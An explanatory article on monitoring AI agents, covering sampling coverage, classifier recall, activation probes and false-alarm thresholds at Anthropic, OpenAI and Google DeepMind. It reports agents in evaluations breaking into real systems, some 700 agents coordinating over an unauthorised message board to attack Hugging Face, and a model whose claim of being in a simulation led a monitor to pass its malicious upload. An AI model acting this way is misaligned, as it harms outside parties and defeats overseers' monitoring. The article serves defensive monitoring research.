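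Even if the figure is right, the sampling rate may not have been the main problem. Before the incidents came to light, some evaluations had been running with unintended internet access. thezvi puts the number of such runs at 141,006, with three incidents of hacking among them, and points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. A random 0.2% sample would have included about 280 of these runs. That would have been plenty to reveal the internet access, provided that Anthropic sampled those evaluations and its monitor checked for unexpected access. But the sample would have had only a 0.6% chance of including any of the three runs in which a model broke into something.

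Anthropic responded by adding blocking monitors where it had relied on sampling. For its internal evaluations, it built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking for these behaviors is a much narrower task than judging whether an agent has done anything wrong, so it should be easier to do on every step.

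Anthropic put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments. A model that loses reward when it triggers an alarm may learn to avoid the alarm instead of the behaviour, so the company modified the classifier to avoid creating that incentive. Most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused at the end of August, for manual review or until an updated classifier was ready.

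It has also asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity. The evaluators should tell the monitor which targets and actions the exercise allows. Without that information, a monitor can't distinguish an assigned attack on a practice target from a real break-in to a stranger's server, because both can involve the same commands.

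Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring "to cover most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", which is the change that matters most for the table. The statement doesn't include the new sampling rates, so the increase in coverage may be small. A class of traffic is "covered" even if the monitor reads only 0.2% of it. If Anthropic extended that rate to an unmonitored tenth of its traffic, its total coverage would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

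### "Eyes on everything"

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to move towards an "eyes on everything" state in its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. It wants to keep comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical development activities, and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. The roadmap still listed the goal, with the same date, on 19 October 2026.

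This would go beyond agent traces. Someone who tampers with a training run might do it through an ordinary employee account without talking to a model, and monitoring agent traffic would not detect that. But the goal covers only "critical" activities, so somebody has to decide which ones qualify, and an agent on a system that nobody considered critical could remain outside the records. The wording also doesn't specify how much of the records the AI would read. Sampling a complete record is very different from reading all of it, although in either case the company can go back and look once it has a reason to.

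Anthropic already runs one type of check on all of its internal token traffic. It began attaching digital signatures to that traffic while building a prototype to verify that outputs come from a particular set of model weights, and the signatures revealed one extremely rare, harmless fault. Checking every signature is relatively easy because it doesn't require understanding the text, but for the same reason the check can't show whether a deletion was authorised.

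### OpenAI's coding-agent monitor

OpenAI's monitor reads the whole interaction: the agent's reasoning, messages, actions and tool calls, and what the tools return. According to yuqianfu, an online writer who compared the two companies' methods, much of Anthropic's public work consists of tools for organising, grouping and summarising large numbers of long transcripts before people review them. OpenAI, in yuqianfu's view, has concentrated more on what a model reveals in its reasoning text, such as signs that it is taking a shortcut or trying to get around a restriction. yuqianfu considers this signal strong but fragile, and Shah and Flynn are also concerned about its fragility.

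With 99.9% coverage, sampling causes very few missed cases if harm is no more common in the unread traffic than elsewhere. A monitor with 80% recall would then detect 79.92% of harmful cases overall. Reading the last 0.1% would add 0.08 percentage points, while raising recall to 90% would add about ten. But on a service with 10 million traces a day, the unread 0.1% is 10,000 traces, which could contain a large share of the harm if they come from an unusual tool or a few exempt users.

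According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees only catch obvious misbehaviour. It would be good evidence of high recall if employees came across harmful transcripts at random. For example, if they had found thirty such transcripts and the monitor had flagged them all, its recall would be at least about 90%, by the rule of three.

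Comparing a monitor's flags with employee reports could overstate its recall. Suppose agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. If the monitor flags all 20 obvious transcripts and 20 of the subtle ones, it has flagged 100% of what employees reported, but its recall is only 40%. The comparison is still useful as a minimum standard, because a monitor that missed things employees had noticed would clearly be inadequate.

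### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

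Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, writes in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI's report on the incident acknowledges that an internal team saw the agents' unauthorised communication as early as late May. That was about six weeks before the attack, but the significance of what the team saw was not escalated. More coverage wouldn't have helped here, because the team had already seen the communication. GovAI's recommendations include publishing the time between an attack and its detection. This case suggests also measuring the time between the first observation and a decision to act.

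The size of the group should have made it easy to find by sampling. A random 1% sample of the agents would have included about 7 of the 700 attackers, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing all of them. Even a 0.2% sample would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one. A single trace might not have shown how many agents were involved, but an agent that posts to an unauthorised message board is suspicious by itself.

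The 99.9% figure refers to OpenAI's internal coding agents, while the Hugging Face attack came from agents in an evaluation. The figure doesn't show how much of that evaluation a monitor was reading. Anthropic read all completions with extended thinking from its common agent software, but its serious incidents also came from evaluations, outside that traffic.

Casar also asks whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the evaluation firm Irregular, noticed unusual activity, including unexpected network traffic, in the evaluation environments before 23 July. He says Anthropic's reply to his first letter, sent on 10 August, didn't address the question.

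### Comparing the two companies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic described | Internal traffic, in five classes | Internal coding agents |
| Published coverage | From all to 0.02%, depending on the class | 99.9% |
| What the monitor reads | Completions alone, or with their prompts | Reasoning, messages, actions, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Evidence on recall discussed by GovAI | Share of synthetic attacks that monitors flag | Monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged |

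OpenAI probably reads more of its coding agents' traffic than Anthropic does, at least with the full context. But Anthropic's figures include types of traffic that OpenAI's figure leaves out, so a single ranking by coverage would compare different things.

Even a fair ranking by coverage wouldn't show which company catches more, because that also depends on recall, and neither company publishes a recall figure for live traffic that outsiders can check. GovAI concluded that outsiders couldn't assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from the published information.

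Synthetic attacks can't fully replace such a figure. A company knows how many it wrote, so it can calculate the share that its monitor flags. But that share applies to live traffic only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. GovAI asks companies to make sure that they do, which is hard for attacks by a misaligned model that nobody has yet observed.

GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring. An outsider could estimate how much harm a company's monitoring catches, and how quickly, if the company published the three measures Google DeepMind tracks (coverage, recall and time-to-response), all for the same traffic, and explained how it measured recall.

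## Choosing the classifier

If a monitor reads all the traffic, the share of harm it catches depends only on its recall. Recall depends on which parts of a trace the classifier reads, what kind of program it is and which examples it was trained on. In published tests, each of these choices has changed recall by tens of percentage points.

### What the classifier reads

A classifier that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the model starts on it, but it can't take into account whether the model would have refused. It also has to infer intent from the wording, and a defender testing a company's own network may word a request much as an attacker would. A classifier that reads only the reply can assess the help the model gave, though a list of commands can be hard to judge without the request. For a single exchange, the operator can have the classifier read both. An agent run may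 contain dozens of messages and tool results, so the operator also has to decide how much of the run the classifier reads at a time, and how often.

Pramod and colleagues compared these options on about 6,200 transcripts. In 582 of them, a user splits a harmful task into pieces and the agent carries it out. Another 583 are harmless counterparts, and 2,828 contain a prompt injection, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947. The rest are variants of the split-up tasks, some with innocent requests mixed in and some in which the agent refuses. The tasks come from existing test sets, but a single language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so real traces may be harder to judge.

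The table shows the recall of five of the 17 monitors tested, all running on Gemma 4 26B. Each figure is for a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | When it gives a score | Recall, split-up requests | Recall, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | The agent's action | Every agent message | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | Every agent message | 94% | 99.7% |
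| Quotes that a first model call picks from the conversation | How suspicious the agent is | Every agent message | 93% | 99.5% |
| Whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks | Every message | 96% | No usable threshold |
| User messages and tool results only | Whether the goal is harmful | Every user message and tool result | 94% | No usable threshold |

The first two monitors are given the same question at the same points and differ only in how much of the conversation they receive. Including the earlier conversation cut the share of missed harmful traces from 22% to 6% on split-up requests, and from 18% to 0.3% on injections. The third monitor did almost as well as the second, although its final verdict was based on the first user message and a few quotes.

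The last two monitors failed on injections because they judge the content of the conversation. Harmful and harmless traces in this test both contain the malicious instruction and differ only in whether the agent obeys it. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor that judged intent flagged 63% of the traces in which the agent had ignored the injection. When Pramod and colleagues changed the last monitor to also read the agent's messages and rate the latest action, it reached 73% recall on injections.

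How often a monitor reads matters mainly for blocking. On split-up requests, the monitor that judged intent gave its first alarm during the harmful part of the run in only 17% of harmful traces, compared with 43% for the one that rated the agent's current action. Much of the gap arose because the intent monitor also scored users' messages, so it often raised the alarm on a request just before the agent acted on it, which the benchmark counts as too early. After an adjustment for this, its timing was about as good as the other monitor's.

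All 17 monitors score every message of some type, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when a monitor reads less often, but the length of the harmful part gives some indication. The median number of messages from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal is 10 for split-up requests but only 2 for injections. A monitor that scored every tenth message would catch a message in a two-message stretch only one time in five.

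### Rules, guard models and prompted monitors

The simplest classifier is a fixed rule that looks for certain words or patterns. Anthropic used something close to this in September 2026 as the first step in a search of about 481 million stored transcripts. The first step looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and the 9.2 million transcripts that matched, about 2%, went to a language model for review. A fixed rule works well when the target has a recognisable form. But it can't distinguish an attack on a server from a visit to a help page, since both involve an address, and it will miss harmful transcripts that match none of its patterns.

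A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually according to a fixed list of harms, so its labels depend on what the list covers. Pramod and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Neither has a category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction, and both did worse on injections than on split-up requests. The researchers checked whether their transcript layout explained the results and found that it made little difference.

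A prompted monitor is more flexible because the operator can change what it looks for by editing its instructions, without any training, but its accuracy depends on how capable the underlying model is. Pramod and colleagues ran the monitor that rates the agent's current action on models of several sizes. On injections, its AUC fell from 0.98 with a model of 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.81 with one of 2 billion. On split-up requests, even the smallest model scored at least 0.90. A small model may therefore be adequate for detecting one kind of harm but poor at detecting another.

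### How an activation probe works

An activation probe reads no text at all. A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far about that token and the text before it. A probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful:

1. The deployed model processes the text as usual, and the probe takes the activations of every token at one layer, often near the middle of the stack.
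2. The probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives every token its own score.
3. It pools the token scores into one score for the whole text, in the simplest case by averaging them.
4. It converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the number exceeds a threshold.

Let x_j be the activations of token j, w the learned weights, b a learned constant and n the number of tokens. A probe that averages then calculates

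**score = σ(b + (1/n) × Σ w·x_j)**

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts w and b until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. The model itself doesn't change.

The deployed model calculates its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. But the operator needs access to those activations, which a company that uses another company's model through an API usually doesn't have. To use a probe on old traces, the operator needs saved activations or must run the texts through the model again. Each new model also requires a new probe, because the old probe's weights don't fit the new model's activations.

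Pooling token scores by averaging them can hide harmful content in long texts. Suppose every harmful token scores +10 and every harmless one −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones averages +4.5. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless text.

Attention pooling reduces the problem by having the probe learn a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. A very long text can still outweigh a short harmful passage. If each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens have only a tenth of the total weight in the 900,000-token prompt.

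Another solution is to take the highest score instead of an average, since harmless text elsewhere can't lower a maximum. But a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token has a one in a million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

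*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these pooling methods on detecting requests for help with cyber attacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompts. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests resemble both legitimate security work and ordinary programming.

The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on different kinds of text. Security experts wrote or selected the short attacks and harmless look-alikes, such as questions about famous past break-ins. The long prompts combined a request with large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team also tested conversations that gradually turn malicious, and attacks disguised by known methods or by a language model.

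The probe selected for further experiments calculates an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Other designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived by itself at some that take a maximum.

For comparison, the team instructed three Gemini models to detect the same attacks. The table shows how often each classifier flagged ordinary harmless prompts and how often it missed attacks.

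| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, attacks over several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
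| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic above, and the ordinary attention probe missed most of them. The selected probe missed 3%, without having trained on any long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. One probe that relied on the maximum alone missed almost no attacks in long prompts but, as expected, flagged many of the harmless ones (7.8%), and a larger version flagged 82%.

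Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results two of those models, Flash and Pro, have a lower weighted error than every probe. The margins of error are wide, so more data could easily change the ranking of the best classifiers. It is safer to conclude that a probe can perform nearly as well as a much more expensive prompted model, but only if it is well designed.

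The weighted error also makes the classifiers look better at catching attacks than they are, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64% but missed about one in four attacks spread over several turns. It missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised, while Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on attacks disguised by known methods, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%. A single recall figure for either classifier would depend mostly on the mix of attacks in the test.

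Google DeepMind now uses misuse probes based on this work in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods hardly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they don't claim that these probes stop a determined attacker. They combine probes with a prompted model, mainly to save money.

### Requests the model would answer

Most tests measure recall on harmful requests, many of which the deployed model would refuse. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10. A monitor that flags 90% of the refused requests and 30% of the answered ones has a recall of 84%, yet it misses seven of the ten requests that led to harm.

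Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two groups separately. He took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. He sent every version to Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

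An indirect request might be milder than the original, and the model would then be right to answer it. To check this, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. The model had refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these (86%), both graders found at least one harmful answer.

He then tested seven monitors that judged only the request, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Four are guard models, two are probes on Gemma's activations, and the seventh, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The first two columns are for indirect requests, and the last covers the 344 requests that the model answered only in a softer form.

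| Monitor | Recall on requests the model refuses | Recall on requests the model answers | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

The same monitors flagged between 76% and 99% of blunt requests. An operator who tested Llama Guard 3 only on blunt requests would measure a recall of 94%, but its recall is 4% on indirect requests that the model answers. Allowing more false alarms didn't remove the gap. Even when the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, they missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

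If a trace counts as harmful only when the model actually helps, the formula for the end-to-end detection rate should use the recall on answered requests. On traffic like Karne's indirect requests, Qwen3Guard would catch 26% of the harm if run on all traces, while gpt-oss-safeguard would catch about 27% if run on a random half. These figures show how much the choice of classifier can matter, but they don't predict any service's detection rate, because nobody knows how common such wording is among real harmful requests.

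Flagging a request that the model would refuse can help a monitor find malicious accounts. Karne argues that such a flag adds nothing, which is true if the monitor only blocks answers.

Operators often run several monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If the two best guards in the table missed requests independently, together they would miss about 79 of the 344. The best of all 21 possible pairs missed 108 and raised more false alarms, flagging 1.8% of harmless prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so the second monitor added very little.

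Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request whenever either monitor did. At a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, no such pair was better than the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for only one pair. Running all seven monitors together at the same rate missed 184 requests and was worse than using the best one alone.

The monitors and the model they protect both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard. He calculated the average difference between the guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests, and added it to the activations for indirect requests that the model answers. The text stayed the same, but the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference calculated from harmless prompts alone raised the share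 to 96%. The guard was evidently reacting largely to how bluntly a request was worded.

This also explains why reading activations didn't help. A probe depends on how the deployed model represents the request, and the requests the model answers are mostly those it doesn't recognise as harmful. A classifier that also read the reply might do better, because a harmful answer can be explicit even when the question isn't. Karne didn't test this.

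### What the classifier learned from

Karne closed most of the gap by changing the guard's training data. He trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the harmful requests, then tested it on others. Before this training, the guard caught 24% of the indirect test requests that the model answers. Training on the original wording of the 450 requests, together with ordinary harmless prompts, raised this to 42%.

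Training the guard on all three wordings of each harmful request raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Every indirect example in its training had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Karne then rewrote the harmless training prompts in the same three ways, and false alarms on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%. Recall was still 89%. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, average recall rose from 44% to 55%.

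After training, the new guard flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4% before. The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that look dangerous to the training data. When Karne added 1,350 of these from a public collection, the false alarm rate fell by only one percentage point and the improvement on the 24 other sets disappeared. The added examples were mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, so the guard learned to classify requests in that style as safe.

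Karne got better results by adding harmless requests that contained alarming words, written at all three levels of directness, and penalizing changes to the guard's earlier scores on harmless text. This lowered the false alarm rate to 4.8%, with recall at 88%. In general, every style of writing should appear among both the harmful and the harmless examples. Karne trained only two guards this way, on single requests in English, so the method may need changes for agent traces.

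Probes need surprisingly few training examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. Each probe had to detect either a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm a person, or a reply that follows the user's instruction. He tested the probes on 14 sets of conversations and considered the training data sufficient once doubling it raised the AUC by no more than 0.01.

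Probes needed 110 to 170 training conversations for high-stakes situations, 110 to 350 for harmful replies, and at least 350 for following instructions. For following instructions, probes trained on the output of two of the four language models were still improving at 590 conversations. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered the AUC by at most 0.06 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for following instructions.

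The difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on another. A probe trained to recognise high-stakes situations in one kind of conversation scored an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instructions, the AUC was 0.80, because an unjustified refusal looks nothing like an answer based on the wrong document. Within any one kind, the probes learned about equally fast for all three subjects.

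Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. If a subject covers K kinds of conversation, and T is the average AUC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, then

**extra data needed = 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)**

The result is the number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind. It is 1 when training on each kind fully prepares the probe for the others (T = 1), and K when the kinds have nothing in common (T = 0.5). With six kinds and T at 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured value was about 5. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 8 of 13 test sets with generated data, which is good enough for a first budget.

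Whether an agent did what it was told is probably closer to the third subject than to the first two. If so, a probe for unauthorised actions needs examples of every kind of action the operator worries about, and the operator can't supply examples of a kind nobody has thought of. Checkervarty's results are also averages over all thresholds, so a probe that has stopped improving by this measure may still have poor recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

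The probes in Karne's test had trained on 3,000 prompts, and more prompts of the same kinds probably would not have improved their results much.

### Anthropic's monitors and its own incidents

Tests on invented attacks don't show how well a monitor would detect a real one. In September 2026, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. None of these monitors had been running during the evaluations. The three main cases involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model.

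Anthropic added blocking monitors after the first incidents came to light, and says they caught the behaviour reliably. It doesn't give a detection rate, and success on those same incidents is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

The classifiers that protect Anthropic's products against cyber misuse would have blocked all three cases. They flagged each case within the first 7,000 tokens, before the end of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When they scored only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every case, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cyber evaluations because they flag any attack, including one that the evaluation requires. Their success here is therefore little evidence of whether they can distinguish an authorised attack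 from an unauthorised one.

Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each action before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic believes this would have stopped both models. It would have denied only 7% of the internal model's actions. That run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block intended exercises.

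Anthropic's offline monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. The company concludes that this monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions.

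This monitor had the complete record of the incident and still classified almost all of it as permitted, so reading every trace would not have helped. Rereading the record would probably have produced the same result, because the same reasoning would have led to it each time.

By a rough calculation, the choice of text mattered much more than coverage. If flags were independent, a monitor that read all of 20 such actions and had a 1% chance of flagging each would have an 18% chance of flagging at least one. A monitor that had a 25% chance of reading each action and a 50% chance of flagging each one it read would have a 93% chance of flagging at least one.

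Pramod and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small experiment with 50 harmful traces. One monitor's recall rose from 70% to 72% when they hid the user's stated intent, and to 84% when they also hid the agent's descriptions of what it was doing. They had set the threshold on unaltered harmless traces, so false alarms may have risen too.

Leaving out the reasoning does not always work, however. With the internal research model, the offline monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm it had done and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that access to reasoning usually helps.

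An operator could have the monitor judge each trace twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and examine the trace if either verdict flags it. This would have flagged all three of Anthropic's cases. It would also roughly double the number of verdicts to pay for, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor flags when it can't read the reasoning. For now, Anthropic has added another offline classifier to its internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and it plans to make the main monitor harder to persuade.

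## Setting the threshold, reviewing flags and measuring misses

The operator chooses the threshold above which a classifier flags a trace. A lower threshold raises recall but also the false-positive rate, because more harmless traces score above it. *StepShield* includes an extreme case, a monitor that looked for fixed patterns and flagged 86% of rogue runs but also 78% of harmless ones. Only 8.9% of the runs it flagged were rogue. Picking runs at random would have worked almost as well, because 8.1% of all runs in the test were rogue.

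### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. On the invented service, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, so the 99% of that range above it is useless to the operator.

The table shows the recall of a classifier with an AUC of 0.95, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless traces follow bell curves of the same width. The last two columns give daily figures for the invented service at full coverage.

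| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful traces flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 8.5 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 2.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.8% | 0.08 | 10 |

Under the same assumption, a monitor with 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, like the one in the example, needs an AUC of about 0.997.

Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so an operator can't work out recall from the AUC and has to measure it at the threshold it plans to use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether monitors could predict if an agent that had just read a prompt injection would obey it. One activation probe had an AUC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, whereas bell curves would predict a recall of about 64%. The comparison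 is rough, because the AUC applies to single attempts and the threshold to groups of ten attempts at the same task. Gao also considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. On two other tasks, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 caught 64% of cases at the same false-alarm limit, while one with a lower AUC of 0.935 caught 72%.

Test sets also contain far more harm than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The paper also tested several detectors and calculated what their precision would be if 2% of runs were attacks. Two of the detectors were small models trained on agents' tool calls. A third, AlignmentCheck, is a prompted monitor that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal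 the user didn't set. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated with the same formula for the invented service, where one trace in a million is harmful.

| Detector | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, 2% attacks | Real flags, one in a million harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 1 in 250,000 |
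| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1 in 65,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 1 in 192,000 |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 1 in 43,000 |

The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUC and recall, but the one on Llama raises more than four times as many false alarms. (The first two rows come from a different test set from the last two, so they aren't directly comparable.)

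Precision also depends on what the harmless runs look like. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those the benchmark's makers included as difficult cases. With attacks making up 2% of runs, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, recommends reporting the false-positive rate on realistic harmless traffic, along with recall for each family of attacks at a strict limit on false alarms.

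### Setting the threshold and keeping it accurate

To set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, the operator scores a set of harmless traces and puts the threshold near the top of their scores. Gao shows that the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of a rate no higher than 5%, even with the threshold at the highest score. A rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, by the rule of three. In one test, Gao had only 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% limit, and so set no threshold, although the monitor had an AUC of 0.87.

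If the operator of the invented service wants half of its flags to be correct, it can allow only about 8 false alarms a day. Confirming such a low rate takes about 3.7 million harmless traces. A random sample of live traffic is almost free enough of harmful traces to use, but it would contain about four, which could push the threshold too high.

False alarms also add up within a trace if the monitor scores each step separately. With a false-positive rate of 5% per step and independent errors, a harmless run of ten steps has a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. For the 68-message run from the first section, a limit of 0.1% per trace would mean about 0.0015% per message. In practice, errors within one trace tend to occur together, which reduces the problem. The operator should therefore measure the rate on whole traces instead of calculating it from single steps.

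A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong when the traffic changes. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19% to 20% on new cases. To simulate agents switching to new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their detectors knew. The neural network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate at 7% or lower. The operator will at least notice a rise in false alarms, because reviewers see them.

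### A day's flags on the invented service

At full coverage, the invented service's monitor flags 8 harmful traces and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, a precision of 0.08%. If a person needs five minutes per flag, the review takes about 830 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Because traffic continues at weekends, the operator would need about 146 full-time employees to have 104 on duty every day. Reviewers would spend 13 person-days for each harmful trace they find.

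A second automated monitor can remove most of this work. Suppose it rereads the flagged traces and keeps 90% of the harmful ones but only 1% of the false alarms. About 107 flags remain, 7 of them real, and people can review them in nine hours. The end-to-end detection rate falls from 80% to 72%. Since the second monitor reads only one trace in a thousand, it can be a much more expensive model than the first.

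The 1% may be too low, because the first monitor has already wrongly flagged these harmless traces, so they are probably harder than average to classify. If the second monitor keeps 10% of them, about 1,000 flags remain, enough work for ten or eleven people. The second monitor also can't recover harmful traces that the first one didn't flag.

If reviewers can't keep up, the operator loses much of the benefit of full coverage. Ten reviewers can handle 960 of the 10,000 flags a day. If they pick flags at random, they review 0.77 harmful traces a day on average, so the end-to-end detection rate is just under 8%. An operator that monitored a random tenth of the traffic and reviewed every flag would catch about as many, at a tenth of the monitoring cost. If the ten reviewers take flags in order of arrival, the backlog reaches about 271,000 flags after thirty days, and a new flag then waits more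 than nine months for review.

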